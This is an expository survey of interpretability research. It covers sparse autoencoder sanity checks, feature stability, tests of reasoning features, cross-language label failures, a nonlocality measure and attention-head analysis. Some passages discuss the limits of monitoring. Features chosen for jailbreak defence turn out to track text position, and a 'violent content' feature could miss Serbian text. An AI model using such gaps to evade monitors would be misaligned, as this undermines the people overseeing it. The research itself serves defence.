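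The choice of which parts of a network to randomise determines what the test can show. To study geography in Pythia-160M, the team kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variance in the coordinates of places. That figure fell to about 38 percent after the random layers, and the last trained layers did significantly better than their random counterparts. The model's later layers had therefore added some geographical structure, although much of it was already in the embeddings. If the team had randomised the embeddings as well, the test could not have separated these two contributions.

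The same test would work for SAE scores, but it would take more compute, because every random network would need its own SAE.

### SAEs with random parts

Comparing against a random network shows whether a score depends on what the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good scores also depend on what the SAE learned.

The first tests used artificial activations built from known directions. Each activation was a 100-entry vector, made by adding up about 20 of 3,200 fixed random directions. Every SAE had the correct width and sparsity. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, with BatchTopK finding 3 of the 3,200.

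In a more realistic version, some directions were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the directions and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its features are wrong.

These percentages are not estimates for language models. The artificial data had one active feature for every five dimensions, while a typical SAE in the team's later experiments had one for every fourteen. Features should be easier to separate when fewer are active per dimension. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions, but the other designs did less badly than in this test.

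For real activations, the team trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared them with three handicapped versions:

- The *Frozen Decoder* SAE has random directions $d_i$ that never change. Training can only adjust when each feature is active and how strongly.
- The *Frozen Encoder* SAE has random encoder weights that never change. Training can only adjust the activation thresholds and the directions.
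- The *Soft-Frozen Decoder* SAE starts with random directions and can move them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which is an angle of about 37 degrees.

The main comparisons come from one layer of Gemma. On label accuracy, the handicapped SAEs scored 0.87 and ordinary ones scored 0.90. On sparse probing with a single feature, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72, and on causal editing they were 0.73 and 0.72. In the editing test, a researcher replaces some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

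These results came from different handicapped SAEs. The Frozen Decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on editing. Its random directions were drawn to match the covariance of real activations, so they were not completely arbitrary. The Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.73 on editing and 0.66 on probing.

### How much a partly frozen SAE can learn

The Soft-Frozen Decoder sounds almost random, but it leaves considerable room for learning. Let $r$ be a feature's random starting direction and $c$ the direction of some concept, both of length 1. Gemma's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so $r$ and $c$ will be almost at right angles. Training can then move the feature's direction to

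$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,c,$$

which also has length 1. It satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the concept. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction being within 0.8 of a given concept is below one in $10^{315}$. That rules out a close match to the concept, but not a similarity of 0.6.

The team also tried stricter limits. The second column of the table shows the result of the calculation above for each limit, and the other columns show the team's results for BatchTopK SAEs. In the last row, the random directions do not follow the covariance of the activations.

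| Minimum similarity to random start | Highest possible similarity to a concept | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (ordinary SAE) | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1.00 (Frozen Decoder) | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Editing gets worse as the directions are more tightly constrained, which suggests that the Soft-Frozen SAE did learn something useful about them. Probing hardly changes, but it depends only on when a feature is active, which the encoder controls. The same is true of labels written from the text that activates a feature. The encoder could learn freely in every row of the table, so good scores on these two tests are less surprising than they first appear.

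The Frozen Encoder is a stricter control for labels and probing. Only about 30 percent of its features had a label accuracy above 0.7, and it scored 0.64 on probing, still well above the 0.5 that guessing gives. With more than 70,000 random features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck.

Korznikov and colleagues hypothesize that ordinary SAEs also get most of their performance by combining nearly random directions. After 5 percent of training, most of one SAE's directions had barely moved, but it already explained 80 percent of the variance, compared with 86 percent at the end.

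Across three layers of the two models, ordinary SAEs were significantly better than the handicapped ones in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. But a probing score of 0.72 means little by itself when an SAE with random directions scores 0.69. The team describes its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. A test that can't distinguish learned features from random ones leaves open whether the learned ones are meaningful.

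### Features that recur across training runs

SAE training starts from random weights, so another control is to repeat it with a different random seed. If an SAE finds the features that the model uses, a second run should find them too.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order. They matched the features of each pair one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

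By this standard, two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, each with about 33,000 features, shared 42 percent of their features. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared 30 percent. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in an average SAE appeared in no other run. Overlap was lower for wider SAEs and increased with longer training. ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs had found that more than 90 percent of features recurred.

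The features an SAE learns also depend heavily on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million activation vectors. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2 percent of the features closely matched features from the larger run after 5 million vectors, and 29 percent did after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to its final level at 5 million, and the label scores showed no consistent trend, so a researcher who looked only at these measures would have stopped training long before the features settled.

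A more favourable reading of these results is that the features that recur are the trustworthy ones. Paulo and Belrose found that recurring features had more accurate labels on average and tended to be active more often. Ghosh and colleagues also cite work by Gerasimov and others suggesting that features which change between runs contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. In that work, the unstable features clustered in small subspaces that recurred across runs. Two runs may therefore produce features that lie in the same plane but point in different directions within it.

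Keeping only recurring features would be a sensible precaution, but a strict filter would discard some features with accurate labels. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its label was accurate 87 percent of the time, yet its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and an unrelated label. The comparison with random networks would also still be necessary, since an SAE trained on a random network might well learn a "papers" feature every time.

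### Whether there is one correct set of features

Runs may disagree partly because training stops short of the best solution, and partly because the best solution isn't unique. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a *canonical* set of features as one that is unique, complete and atomic (no feature in it breaks down into smaller ones). Many researchers had hoped that a wide enough SAE would find such a set.

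Stitching tests whether an SAE is complete by adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the new feature carries information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, which is now included twice. In a test on GPT-2 Small, 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 features, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". Smaller SAEs are therefore incomplete, not just less specific.

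To test whether SAE features are atomic, researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of a large SAE. The meta-SAE describes each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones. It broke the direction for Albert Einstein into parts labelled as scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that start with E. Given only the labels of the parts, a language model picked the right original feature from five options 73 percent of the time.

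Leask and colleagues attribute these compound features to the sparsity penalty, which favours absorption in the same way. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, an SAE could learn six features and use two of them for a blue square. A wide SAE has room for a feature for each of the nine combinations, so it can represent a blue square with only one, even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

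The Einstein example is less conclusive than the argument about colours and shapes. The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so the rest may include something specific to Einstein. A person is also more than a list of attributes, and later layers may well use the combination as a unit. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that works best for the task, but they don't rule out canonical features.

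*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that an SAE's design also matters, because each design can isolate only concepts with a certain geometry. For example, a ReLU or JumpReLU feature has a flat boundary, so it can't pick out the middle one of three groups of activations that lie along a line.

A TopK SAE separates concepts by angle instead. With all biases at zero, doubling an activation vector doubles every weighted sum and leaves their order unchanged, so the same features stay active. Such an SAE can't assign different features to two concepts whose vectors differ only in length. A TopK SAE also uses a fixed number of features per token, which suits only concepts that all occupy the same number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, an SAE for concepts that break these assumptions, and it found some that the other SAEs had missed.

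An SAE's failure to find a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it. Agreement between runs is also less reassuring if every run used the same design, because all the runs would share that design's bias.

Statisticians call this a problem of *identifiability*, meaning whether unlimited data could single out one answer. Joshi and colleagues point to proofs that no method can recover hidden variables from observations without further assumptions. Sparsity is one such assumption. Another approach is to collect more informative data. Sparse shift autoencoders, for example, learn from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. Under certain conditions, they provably recover those concepts, apart from their order and scale. But they can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together.

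Interventions help, but some aren't informative enough. Méloux and colleagues give the example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components and outputs 1 if either component is 1. Ablating only the second component changes nothing, so the first seems to explain the behaviour by itself. Ablating only the first suggests instead that the second explains it. Forcing either component to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output, which shows that both are connected to it. In a large network, researchers usually don't know in advance which interventions would distinguish between the competing explanations.

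## Telling an abstract feature from a surface cue

Comparisons with random networks cast the most doubt on features for single words. They would cast less doubt on a feature for backtracking, where a writer drops one approach and tries another. But a feature for the word "wait" is easily mistaken for a backtracking feature, a problem that also arises with steering.

A feature is abstract, as the term is used here, if it stays active when the wording, language or script changes but the meaning doesn't, and stays inactive when the usual surface cue appears without the meaning. ("Abstraction" has other senses in philosophy and in work on causal models.) The table applies both conditions to a backtracking feature.

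| Text | Feature for backtracking | Feature for "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait, that's negative. Try the other root." | Active | Active |
| "The road was closed, so they turned round and took the ferry." | Active | Inactive |
| "Please wait in the hall." | Inactive | Active |

A model's step-by-step reasoning contains many passages like the first. Researchers can't use these to tell the two features apart, so they have to find or write passages of the other two kinds.

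### Testing features for reasoning

Several groups have looked for reasoning features by comparing activations on step-by-step reasoning with activations on other text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* by George Ma and colleagues tests the features this method finds, using six open models and 22 configurations of model, layer, dataset and ranking method. In each configuration, they took up to 100 features whose activation differed most between 64-token passages of reasoning and of ordinary web text.

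For each feature, the team found the words and short phrases that activated it most strongly in reasoning text and inserted a few of them into web text. They tried several insertion methods and kept the one with the largest effect. The insertions significantly raised the activation of 45 to 90 percent of the features in the 14 main configurations, and of as few as 43 percent in the other models.

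These percentages include small effects, because a feature counted if the inserted words raised its average activation by at least 0.2 standard deviations. If activations followed a bell curve, a rise of exactly 0.2 would mean that a passage with the words had a higher activation than one without them only 56 percent of the time. With a threshold of 0.8 standard deviations, the share of features that counted was 23 to 66 percent in the main configurations and at most 8 percent in the two Gemma 2 models. So a few words can activate many supposed reasoning features, but how many depends heavily on the model and the threshold.

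The team then ran a harder test on the features that passed this one. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, read the passages that activated a feature and guessed what pattern they shared. It then wrote texts with the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrases of the passages that kept the reasoning but changed the wording. A text without reasoning counted against the feature if it produced at least half of the feature's highest activation, and a paraphrase counted against it if it produced less than 5 percent of that maximum. The team tested 248 features from the main configurations and 117 from three other models, and classified none of them as a genuine reasoning feature.

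One of these features was active on passages of the form "To do X, I first need to … Then I must …". It was also active on directions for tourists visiting a ruined temple, but not on reworded versions of the passages that activated it most, so it seems to represent a sentence pattern.

Other cases are less clear. One counterexample that supposedly contained no reasoning was a plan for packing fragile china, which some people would call reasoning about a physical task. One paraphrase was a general remark about shortcuts for multiplying large numbers, with no calculation in it, so the feature's inactivity may have been correct. Because no feature passed, it is hard to judge how strict the test is. Running the same procedure on a feature for a simpler concept, such as a famous landmark, would show whether any feature can pass ten rounds of adversarial examples from a language model.

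Another of the team's results doesn't depend on these judgements. They used two reasoning datasets, one of difficult maths problems and one of general questions, and listed the top 100 features for each. Features for reasoning in general should have appeared on both lists, but for the Gemma 3 models the lists had only 11 to 32 features in common.

The study covers single features selected in this way. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, a model could spread information about reasoning over many features, or an SAE feature could respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning. In either case, no feature would pass the test.

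### Why an SAE might learn the cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect cue features. Suppose the activation vector for a piece of reasoning has two parts:

$$h = a\,v + b\,g.$$

The direction $v$ represents the cue and is the same every time. The vector $g$ represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as phrasing and the order of steps. It has an average squared length of 1 and is spread evenly over $n$ other directions. Suppose also that these $n + 1$ directions are all at right angles to each other, that the SAE already has a feature for each, and that a feature's activation can be negative.

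With an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best code shrinks every coefficient towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets those smaller than that to zero. If $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the threshold is 0.2, and the cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.8. If the varied part covers 4 directions, its coefficients are typically around 0.5, and the code retains about half of that part's squared length. If it covers 100 directions, its coefficients are typically around 0.1, and only about 1 percent remains. The varied part has the same total length in both cases, but with 100 directions nearly all of its coefficients fall below the threshold. A TopK SAE has a similar problem, since it can't cover 100 directions with a handful of active features.

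This problem is separate from feature absorption. The SAE drops the behaviour because it varies in too many ways.

The argument assumes that the cue is the only thing all the examples share. If reasoning also had a stable direction, the SAE could retain it as easily as the cue. The mathematics therefore explains how an SAE *could* learn a feature for "wait" instead of one for backtracking, but only experiments can show whether real models represent reasoning without such a direction. The team presents the mathematical model as motivation for the experiments, which seems right.

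Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, offer a simpler explanation based on the training data. Some short token sequences are millions of times as common as others, and a model's activations at a token depend largely on that token and the few before it. An SAE can therefore greatly reduce its average error by memorising common words and phrases. They estimate that 35 to 45 percent of the features in a published set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small mainly reconstruct common single tokens.

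If that is the cause, an SAE that gets the common tokens for free should learn fewer such features. Dooms and Wilhelm tested this by adding a learned vector $w_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary to the reconstruction:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + w_t.$$

In the new SAEs, single tokens by themselves activated fewer than 5 percent of the features. The researchers also rated features on a scale from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep meaning), without knowing which SAE each came from. The average rating rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK SAEs. This second result is tentative because they rated only 20 features per SAE, but both changes are in the direction the explanation predicts.

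### Grammar shared across languages

The evidence for abstraction is stronger for grammar. Translation changes almost every word while keeping the meaning, and languages mark categories such as number, gender and tense in very different ways. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025), Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues looked for features that respond to the same category in many languages. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, whose training text was mostly English, and of Aya 23 8B, which was built for 23 languages.

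For each category and language, the team trained a linear probe and found the 32 SAE features with the most influence on the probe's output. They compared the lists for different languages by dividing the number of shared features by the total number of distinct features across the lists. This overlap reached 50 percent for some categories. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. Another responded to plural nouns across languages, so it can't simply be a detector for words that end in *s*.

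To test how much the probes depended on shared features, the researchers ablated every feature that was on the list for at least two languages. Average probe accuracy in Llama fell to 61 percent, close to chance. Some drop was inevitable because they had chosen these features for their influence on the probes. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of the features was more informative. It lowered accuracy to 67 percent, so a small set of very multilingual features accounted for most of the effect.

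To test whether Llama itself uses these features, the team also clamped them one at a time while it translated between English, German and French. Clamping one feature often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, and rarely changed the other categories. Side effects seem less of a problem here than in Mueller and colleagues' tests with artificial sentences, but this measure was more lenient because it counted a side effect only if it changed another probe's answer.

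For some categories, a single feature wasn't enough. Brinkmann and colleagues also chose the features by hand and tuned their strengths, often to values beyond the normal range. Some features that strongly influenced the probes had little effect on what the model wrote. The study is good evidence that some grammatical features don't depend on the words of one language. It provides less evidence about the other condition for abstraction, because the team didn't write texts designed to activate a "plural" feature without any plurals.

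### The same sentences in two scripts

Translation changes the wording and the language together. Serbian allows a more controlled test, because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets and a fixed rule converts one into the other. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian in both alphabets. Each sentence also had a paraphrase, which native speakers checked.

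Karne recorded which SAE features were active at the last token of each sentence in Gemma 3 27B. The measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the same calculation that Brinkmann and colleagues used:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

| Texts compared | What differs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Latin and in Cyrillic | Script | 0.73 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.66 |
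| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.57 at the best layer |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | All of these and the meaning | 0.13 |

The 0.57 comes from the best layer, while the other figures are averages over all layers. If two sentences activate the same number of features, an overlap of 0.57 means they share about 73 percent of them, and 0.13 means about 23 percent. Comparing the best layer with an average somewhat exaggerates the gap, but the gap is wide enough that this probably matters little.

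The overlap shows that many features don't depend on a particular alphabet or set of words, but not how much of the meaning they capture. The unrelated sentences were about different topics, so features that only track topics, such as skiing or Poland, would produce a high overlap between two versions of a sentence about a Polish skier. A better comparison would use sentences about the same topic that make different claims, such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". A model might well activate nearly the same features for both.

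### Labels that fail in Serbian

Karne then tested whether the labels of individual features hold in every version of a sentence. The test used features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose Neuronpedia labels described a topic or meaning. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" should also be active on the other versions of a sentence about an Olympic athlete. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the feature was not active on another version.

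| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

At layer 53, features missed the Serbian versions 30.1 percent of the time on average, about four times as often as they missed the English paraphrases. At layer 16, the ratio was only about 1.4. The "Olympic athletes" feature, for example, was active on three of the four forms of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier, but inactive on the Serbian Cyrillic form.

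Some of the gap between languages comes from how Karne selected the features. Every feature in the test had already been active on an English and a Russian version of the sentence, so it was more likely to be active on other English and Russian versions. This doesn't explain the gap between Serbian in Latin script and Serbian in Cyrillic, which have the same words and meaning. If anything, the selection should have favored Cyrillic, because the Russian texts used for it were also in Cyrillic.

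Karne suggests that features are less reliable for kinds of text that are rarer in the training data. English makes up around 45 percent of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, Russian 5 to 6 percent, and Serbian about 0.2 percent. Online, people write Serbian more often in Latin script than in Cyrillic. The order of the results fits this explanation, but three languages are too few to establish it.

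Gemma may still understand the Serbian sentences, because a different feature may carry the same information, as with the general features that miss words like "short". But the label wrongly implies that *this* feature tracks the concept wherever it appears. The passages behind a label are mostly in the languages the model handles best. Someone who monitored a model with a "violent content" feature could miss such content in Serbian, and nothing in the label would indicate this limit.

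### How much context a feature depends on

Paraphrases and counterexamples take a lot of work, and a language model usually has to write or judge them. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) proposes a measure based on how many of the preceding tokens affect a feature's activation, which requires no paraphrases or counterexamples.

Let $z$ be the feature's activation at position $T$ and $x_t$ the embedding of the token at position $t$. The influence of position $t$ is the squared length of the gradient, which measures how much a small change to that embedding could change the activation. Dividing by the total influence gives each position's share, $p_t$, and nonlocality is the entropy of these shares:

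$$p_t = \frac{\|\partial z/\partial x_t\|^2}{\sum_{s \le T}\|\partial z/\partial x_s\|^2}, \qquad H = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

With four positions, $H$ is 0 bits if only one position matters and 2 bits if all four matter equally. The quantity $2^H$ is the equivalent number of equally important positions.

| Shares of influence | $H$ in bits | $2^H$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
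| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.36 | 2.6 |
| ½, ½, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 2 | 4 |

The team averaged $H$ over a feature's 32 strongest activations, usually with 128 tokens of context, which makes the maximum 7 bits. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature for the name "Robert" scored near the bottom of the scale. A feature for words that introduce relative clauses scored 3.2 bits, equivalent to an even spread over about 9 positions, and one for expressions of uncertainty scored 5.0 bits, equivalent to an even spread over 32.

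To compare nonlocality with the falsification tests, Lin and colleagues repeated the word-insertion experiment on a version of Llama trained to reason. In four layers, features with higher nonlocality tended to be harder to activate by inserting a few of the words most associated with them (rank correlations between −0.39 and −0.46). When a feature that the inserted words strongly activated was compared with one that they didn't, the second had higher nonlocality 73 to 84 percent of the time.

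They also scored each feature by how much of its activation it kept when a language model paraphrased the text, minus how much it kept when they shuffled the text's tokens. Over 96 features, this score had a correlation of only 0.27 with nonlocality. These correlations are real but modest. Nonlocality accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the features' ranks in the strongest case, and about 7 percent for paraphrases. So nonlocality could help a researcher decide which features to test first, but it can't replace the tests.

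The amount of context a feature uses also doesn't determine how abstract it is. A feature that tracks whether a passage is in capital letters, or how long its sentences are, might depend on dozens of tokens and still represent a surface property. A feature for plural nouns could detect the category from a single word in any of 20 languages. It would have low nonlocality but still be abstract by the test of staying the same across languages.

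Nonlocality doesn't correlate with a feature's topic either. Lin and colleagues give the example of two features that might both be labeled "beauty", one active on the word itself and the other active when a passage describes a beautiful scene. When they grouped features with similar labels, each group spanned most of the nonlocality scale. The measure is therefore a useful supplement to labels, since it can separate features that share one.

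Lin and colleagues used nonlocality to examine features chosen for defending a model against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. Earlier researchers had selected features that differed between harmful requests by themselves and the same requests inside a harmless-looking wrapper. Lin and colleagues reproduced the selection and found that 21 of the 25 features were active almost only at the first position of the unwrapped request. These 21 features have zero nonlocality because the first position has no earlier context.

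Steering with those 21 features raised the share of wrapped attacks that the model resisted from 51 to 91 percent. Steering with the other four, which did respond to content, didn't help. A random direction of the same strength as the 21 raised the share to 63 percent, so part of the improvement was not specific to these features. The 21 features appear to mark the start of a text, though it would have been natural to label them something like "harmful intent", and the steering results would have seemed to confirm that label.

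### Features for whole passages

Since backtracking takes at least a sentence or two, the activation vector at a single token may be the wrong place to look for it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained SAEs on chunks of 32 to 512 tokens instead. For a chunk $A$ with $L$ tokens, the SAE receives the average activation vector,

$$\mu_A = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} h_t.$$

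One version, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs the average of the activations in a chunk of text. In a chunk of 128 tokens, the activations at a single "wait" make up less than 1 percent of the average, so a feature for that word reduces the error much less than it would if the model were reconstructing that token alone. Another version, Cross-Chunk, predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document. The neighbour may share the topic but few of the words, which should favour features for the topic. Both versions use BatchTopK to enforce sparsity, and the team compared them with two token-level designs trained on the same billion tokens of text.

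The comparison included a random sample of 1,000 features from each SAE. For each feature, a language model was given ten strongly activating passages from different documents, with the SAE's identity hidden. The feature counted as high-level if one concept or function fitted at least six of the passages and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, was enough to explain them. By this standard, 34.8 percent of Mean-Chunk features were high-level, compared with 17.2 percent for a standard BatchTopK SAE.

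The doubling is substantial, and a random sample is more convincing than chosen examples. But nearly two-thirds of the Mean-Chunk features still failed. The census is also a weaker test than the two conditions for abstraction. The judge received only passages that activated the feature, so the census could not test whether a paraphrase would have made it inactive.

In a separate experiment on reasoning, Wang and colleagues did vary the wording. They chose the best single feature from each SAE for each of five kinds of reasoning, including planning, induction and backtracking. They then tested these features on rewritten passages, some with the reasoning but none of the usual cue words, and others with the cue words but no reasoning. Mean-Chunk's backtracking feature detected 66 percent of the backtracking passages without cue words, while both token-level SAEs' features detected less than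 5 percent.

However, the rewritten passages put the token-level SAEs at a disadvantage. The team took the words that most activated the token-level features, removed them from the passages that still contained reasoning, and kept them in the passages that didn't. They did nothing comparable with the patterns that activated the chunk-level features. The experiment therefore confirms that the token-level features depended on particular words, which agrees with the results of Ma and colleagues, but it probably exaggerates how much better the chunk-level features are.

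The BatchTopK SAE's backtracking feature seemed to depend on cue words partly because the team scored each document by its single most active token. When they instead pooled activations over chunks and reset the threshold, the feature rejected 24 percentage points more of the passages that had only cue words, but detected 31 points fewer of the original backtracking passages.

A fairer comparison would apply Ma and colleagues' procedure to chunk-level features, using a language model to search for weaknesses specific to each feature. Averaging may replace one kind of surface cue with another, because a style or format that runs through a whole passage survives averaging as well as the passage's meaning does. Averaging also discards information researchers often want, since a chunk-level feature can indicate that a passage contains backtracking but not at which word the backtracking starts.

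## Working out what an attention head does

An SAE feature has one activation at each token, so a researcher can collect and read the passages where it is highest. At each position, an attention head produces an attention weight for every token so far and a vector that it adds to the residual stream, so researchers have no single number to rank passages by. They usually start with the attention weights because these are the easiest part to look at. They then examine the head's matrices, measure how its output changes the next-token scores, and finally remove or replace that output.

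### The dispute over attention weights

A head's attention weights often look meaningful when plotted as a grid. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review by Kadem and Zheng (2026), describes early work on heads that linked verbs to their objects ("baked" to "cake") or pronouns to the people they refer to ("her" to "lawyer"). However, the words with the most attention aren't necessarily the reason for the model's prediction.

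Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this idea on models with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which processes text one word after another. One model rated a film review as strongly negative, with an output of 0.01 and most of its attention on the word "waste". They found a different set of weights, focused on "was", that gave the same output. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. Across seven classification datasets, the average rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of each word's importance ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, the correlation ranged from 0.65 to 0.81.

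The gap between the two models suggests that the problem comes from the recurrent network. Its vector at "was" already contains information about the words around it, so a classifier can learn about "waste" by attending to "was".

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one. Some of the datasets were poor tests because the model hardly needed attention. On one set of news articles, giving every word equal attention lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960.

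The best evidence for attention in *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) came from transferring a recurrent model's attention weights to a simpler model that had no access to context. In recognising diabetes from hospital records, the simpler model had an F1 score of 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with the recurrent model's weights. The recurrent model's weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) found that attention "noisily predicts" importance, but that gradients sometimes predict it better.

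These experiments mostly concerned older architectures, but the problem with "was" also applies to transformers. After the first layer, the residual stream at a token can hold information that earlier heads moved there from other tokens. An attention pattern shows which positions a head reads from, but not what information it reads there or passes on.

### Reading the head's matrices

For a head near the input, researchers can calculate which tokens would attend to which without running the model on any text. They take a vector for every token in the vocabulary and compute the score $x^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, y$ for each pair of vectors $x$ and $y$.

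Head L1H5, in the second layer of GPT-2 Small, gives unusually clear results. The token "cat" attends to "dog" and "horse", "red" to other colours, and "Monday" to other days. But tokens don't attend to copies of themselves, even when the capitalisation differs. If a text contains no other member of the category, the token attends to the marker at the start. Word order has almost no influence on these patterns.

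The missing self-attention is odd, because a vector is normally more similar to itself than to anything else. A token's score with itself depends only on the symmetric part of $W_Q^\top W_K$, and equals

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,(p_i \cdot x)^2,$$

where the $p_i$ are that part's eigenvectors and the $\lambda_i$ its eigenvalues. A negative eigenvalue lowers the score of any token with a large component in that direction. Suppose one direction means "animal", with eigenvalue 1, and another distinguishes cats from dogs, with eigenvalue −1. If "cat" is $(1, 1)$ and "dog" is $(1, -1)$, the score of "cat" with "dog" is $1 + 1 = 2$, while its score with itself is $1 - 1 = 0$.

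In L1H5, 33 of 64 eigenvalues are negative. The count alone is weak evidence, since about half the eigenvalues of a random matrix would also be negative. Shrinking the negative eigenvalues gives stronger evidence, because tokens then attend to themselves more while the grouping into categories survives. This explains where the head attends, but not what it writes.

The method also becomes less reliable in later layers, where a position's vector depends on the rest of the text, so a calculation on isolated tokens can miss a head's main function.

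### From the head's output to the prediction

Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, researchers can calculate how much one head directly raises the score of a token $y$. If $u_y$ is the row of the output matrix for that token, the contribution from position $j$ is

$$\varphi_{ij} = A_{ij}\; u_y^\top W_O\, v_j,$$

apart from a final rescaling step. This combines where the head attends with what it writes. A head can attend strongly to a word and contribute nothing to the answer, or attend weakly and contribute a lot. The calculation misses heads that work through later heads, however, because their direct contribution may be close to zero.

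Ablation includes these indirect effects, but its result depends on what replaces the head's output. Replacing it with zero is arbitrary, since later components may rely on the head's average output. Mean ablation substitutes that average, so it removes only the information that varies from text to text. Kadem and Zheng point out that neither version handles redundancy well, because two heads that do the same job can both look unimportant.

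### The induction head, step by step

The best-known named head continues a pattern that has appeared before. In a text of the form "A B … A", an *induction head* makes B more likely to come next. It depends on a second head in an earlier layer, called a *previous-token head*:

1. At the first B, the previous-token head attends to the A just before it and writes into B's position that the preceding token was A.
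2. At the second A, the induction head's query matches keys that carry the information "the preceding token was A". It therefore attends to B.
3. The induction head's output-value part copies B, which raises the score of B as the next token.

A one-layer model can't form an induction head, which attends from a token A to the token B that followed an earlier A, and predicts B again. An attention score depends only on the vectors at the two positions, and without an earlier head the vector at B contains no information about A. For the same reason, a calculation on isolated tokens would miss what the induction head does.

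*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines an induction head by two properties on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, which is called prefix matching, and its output must raise the score of the token it attends to. Because the tokens are random, a head can't succeed by attending to words that just seem like plausible continuations.

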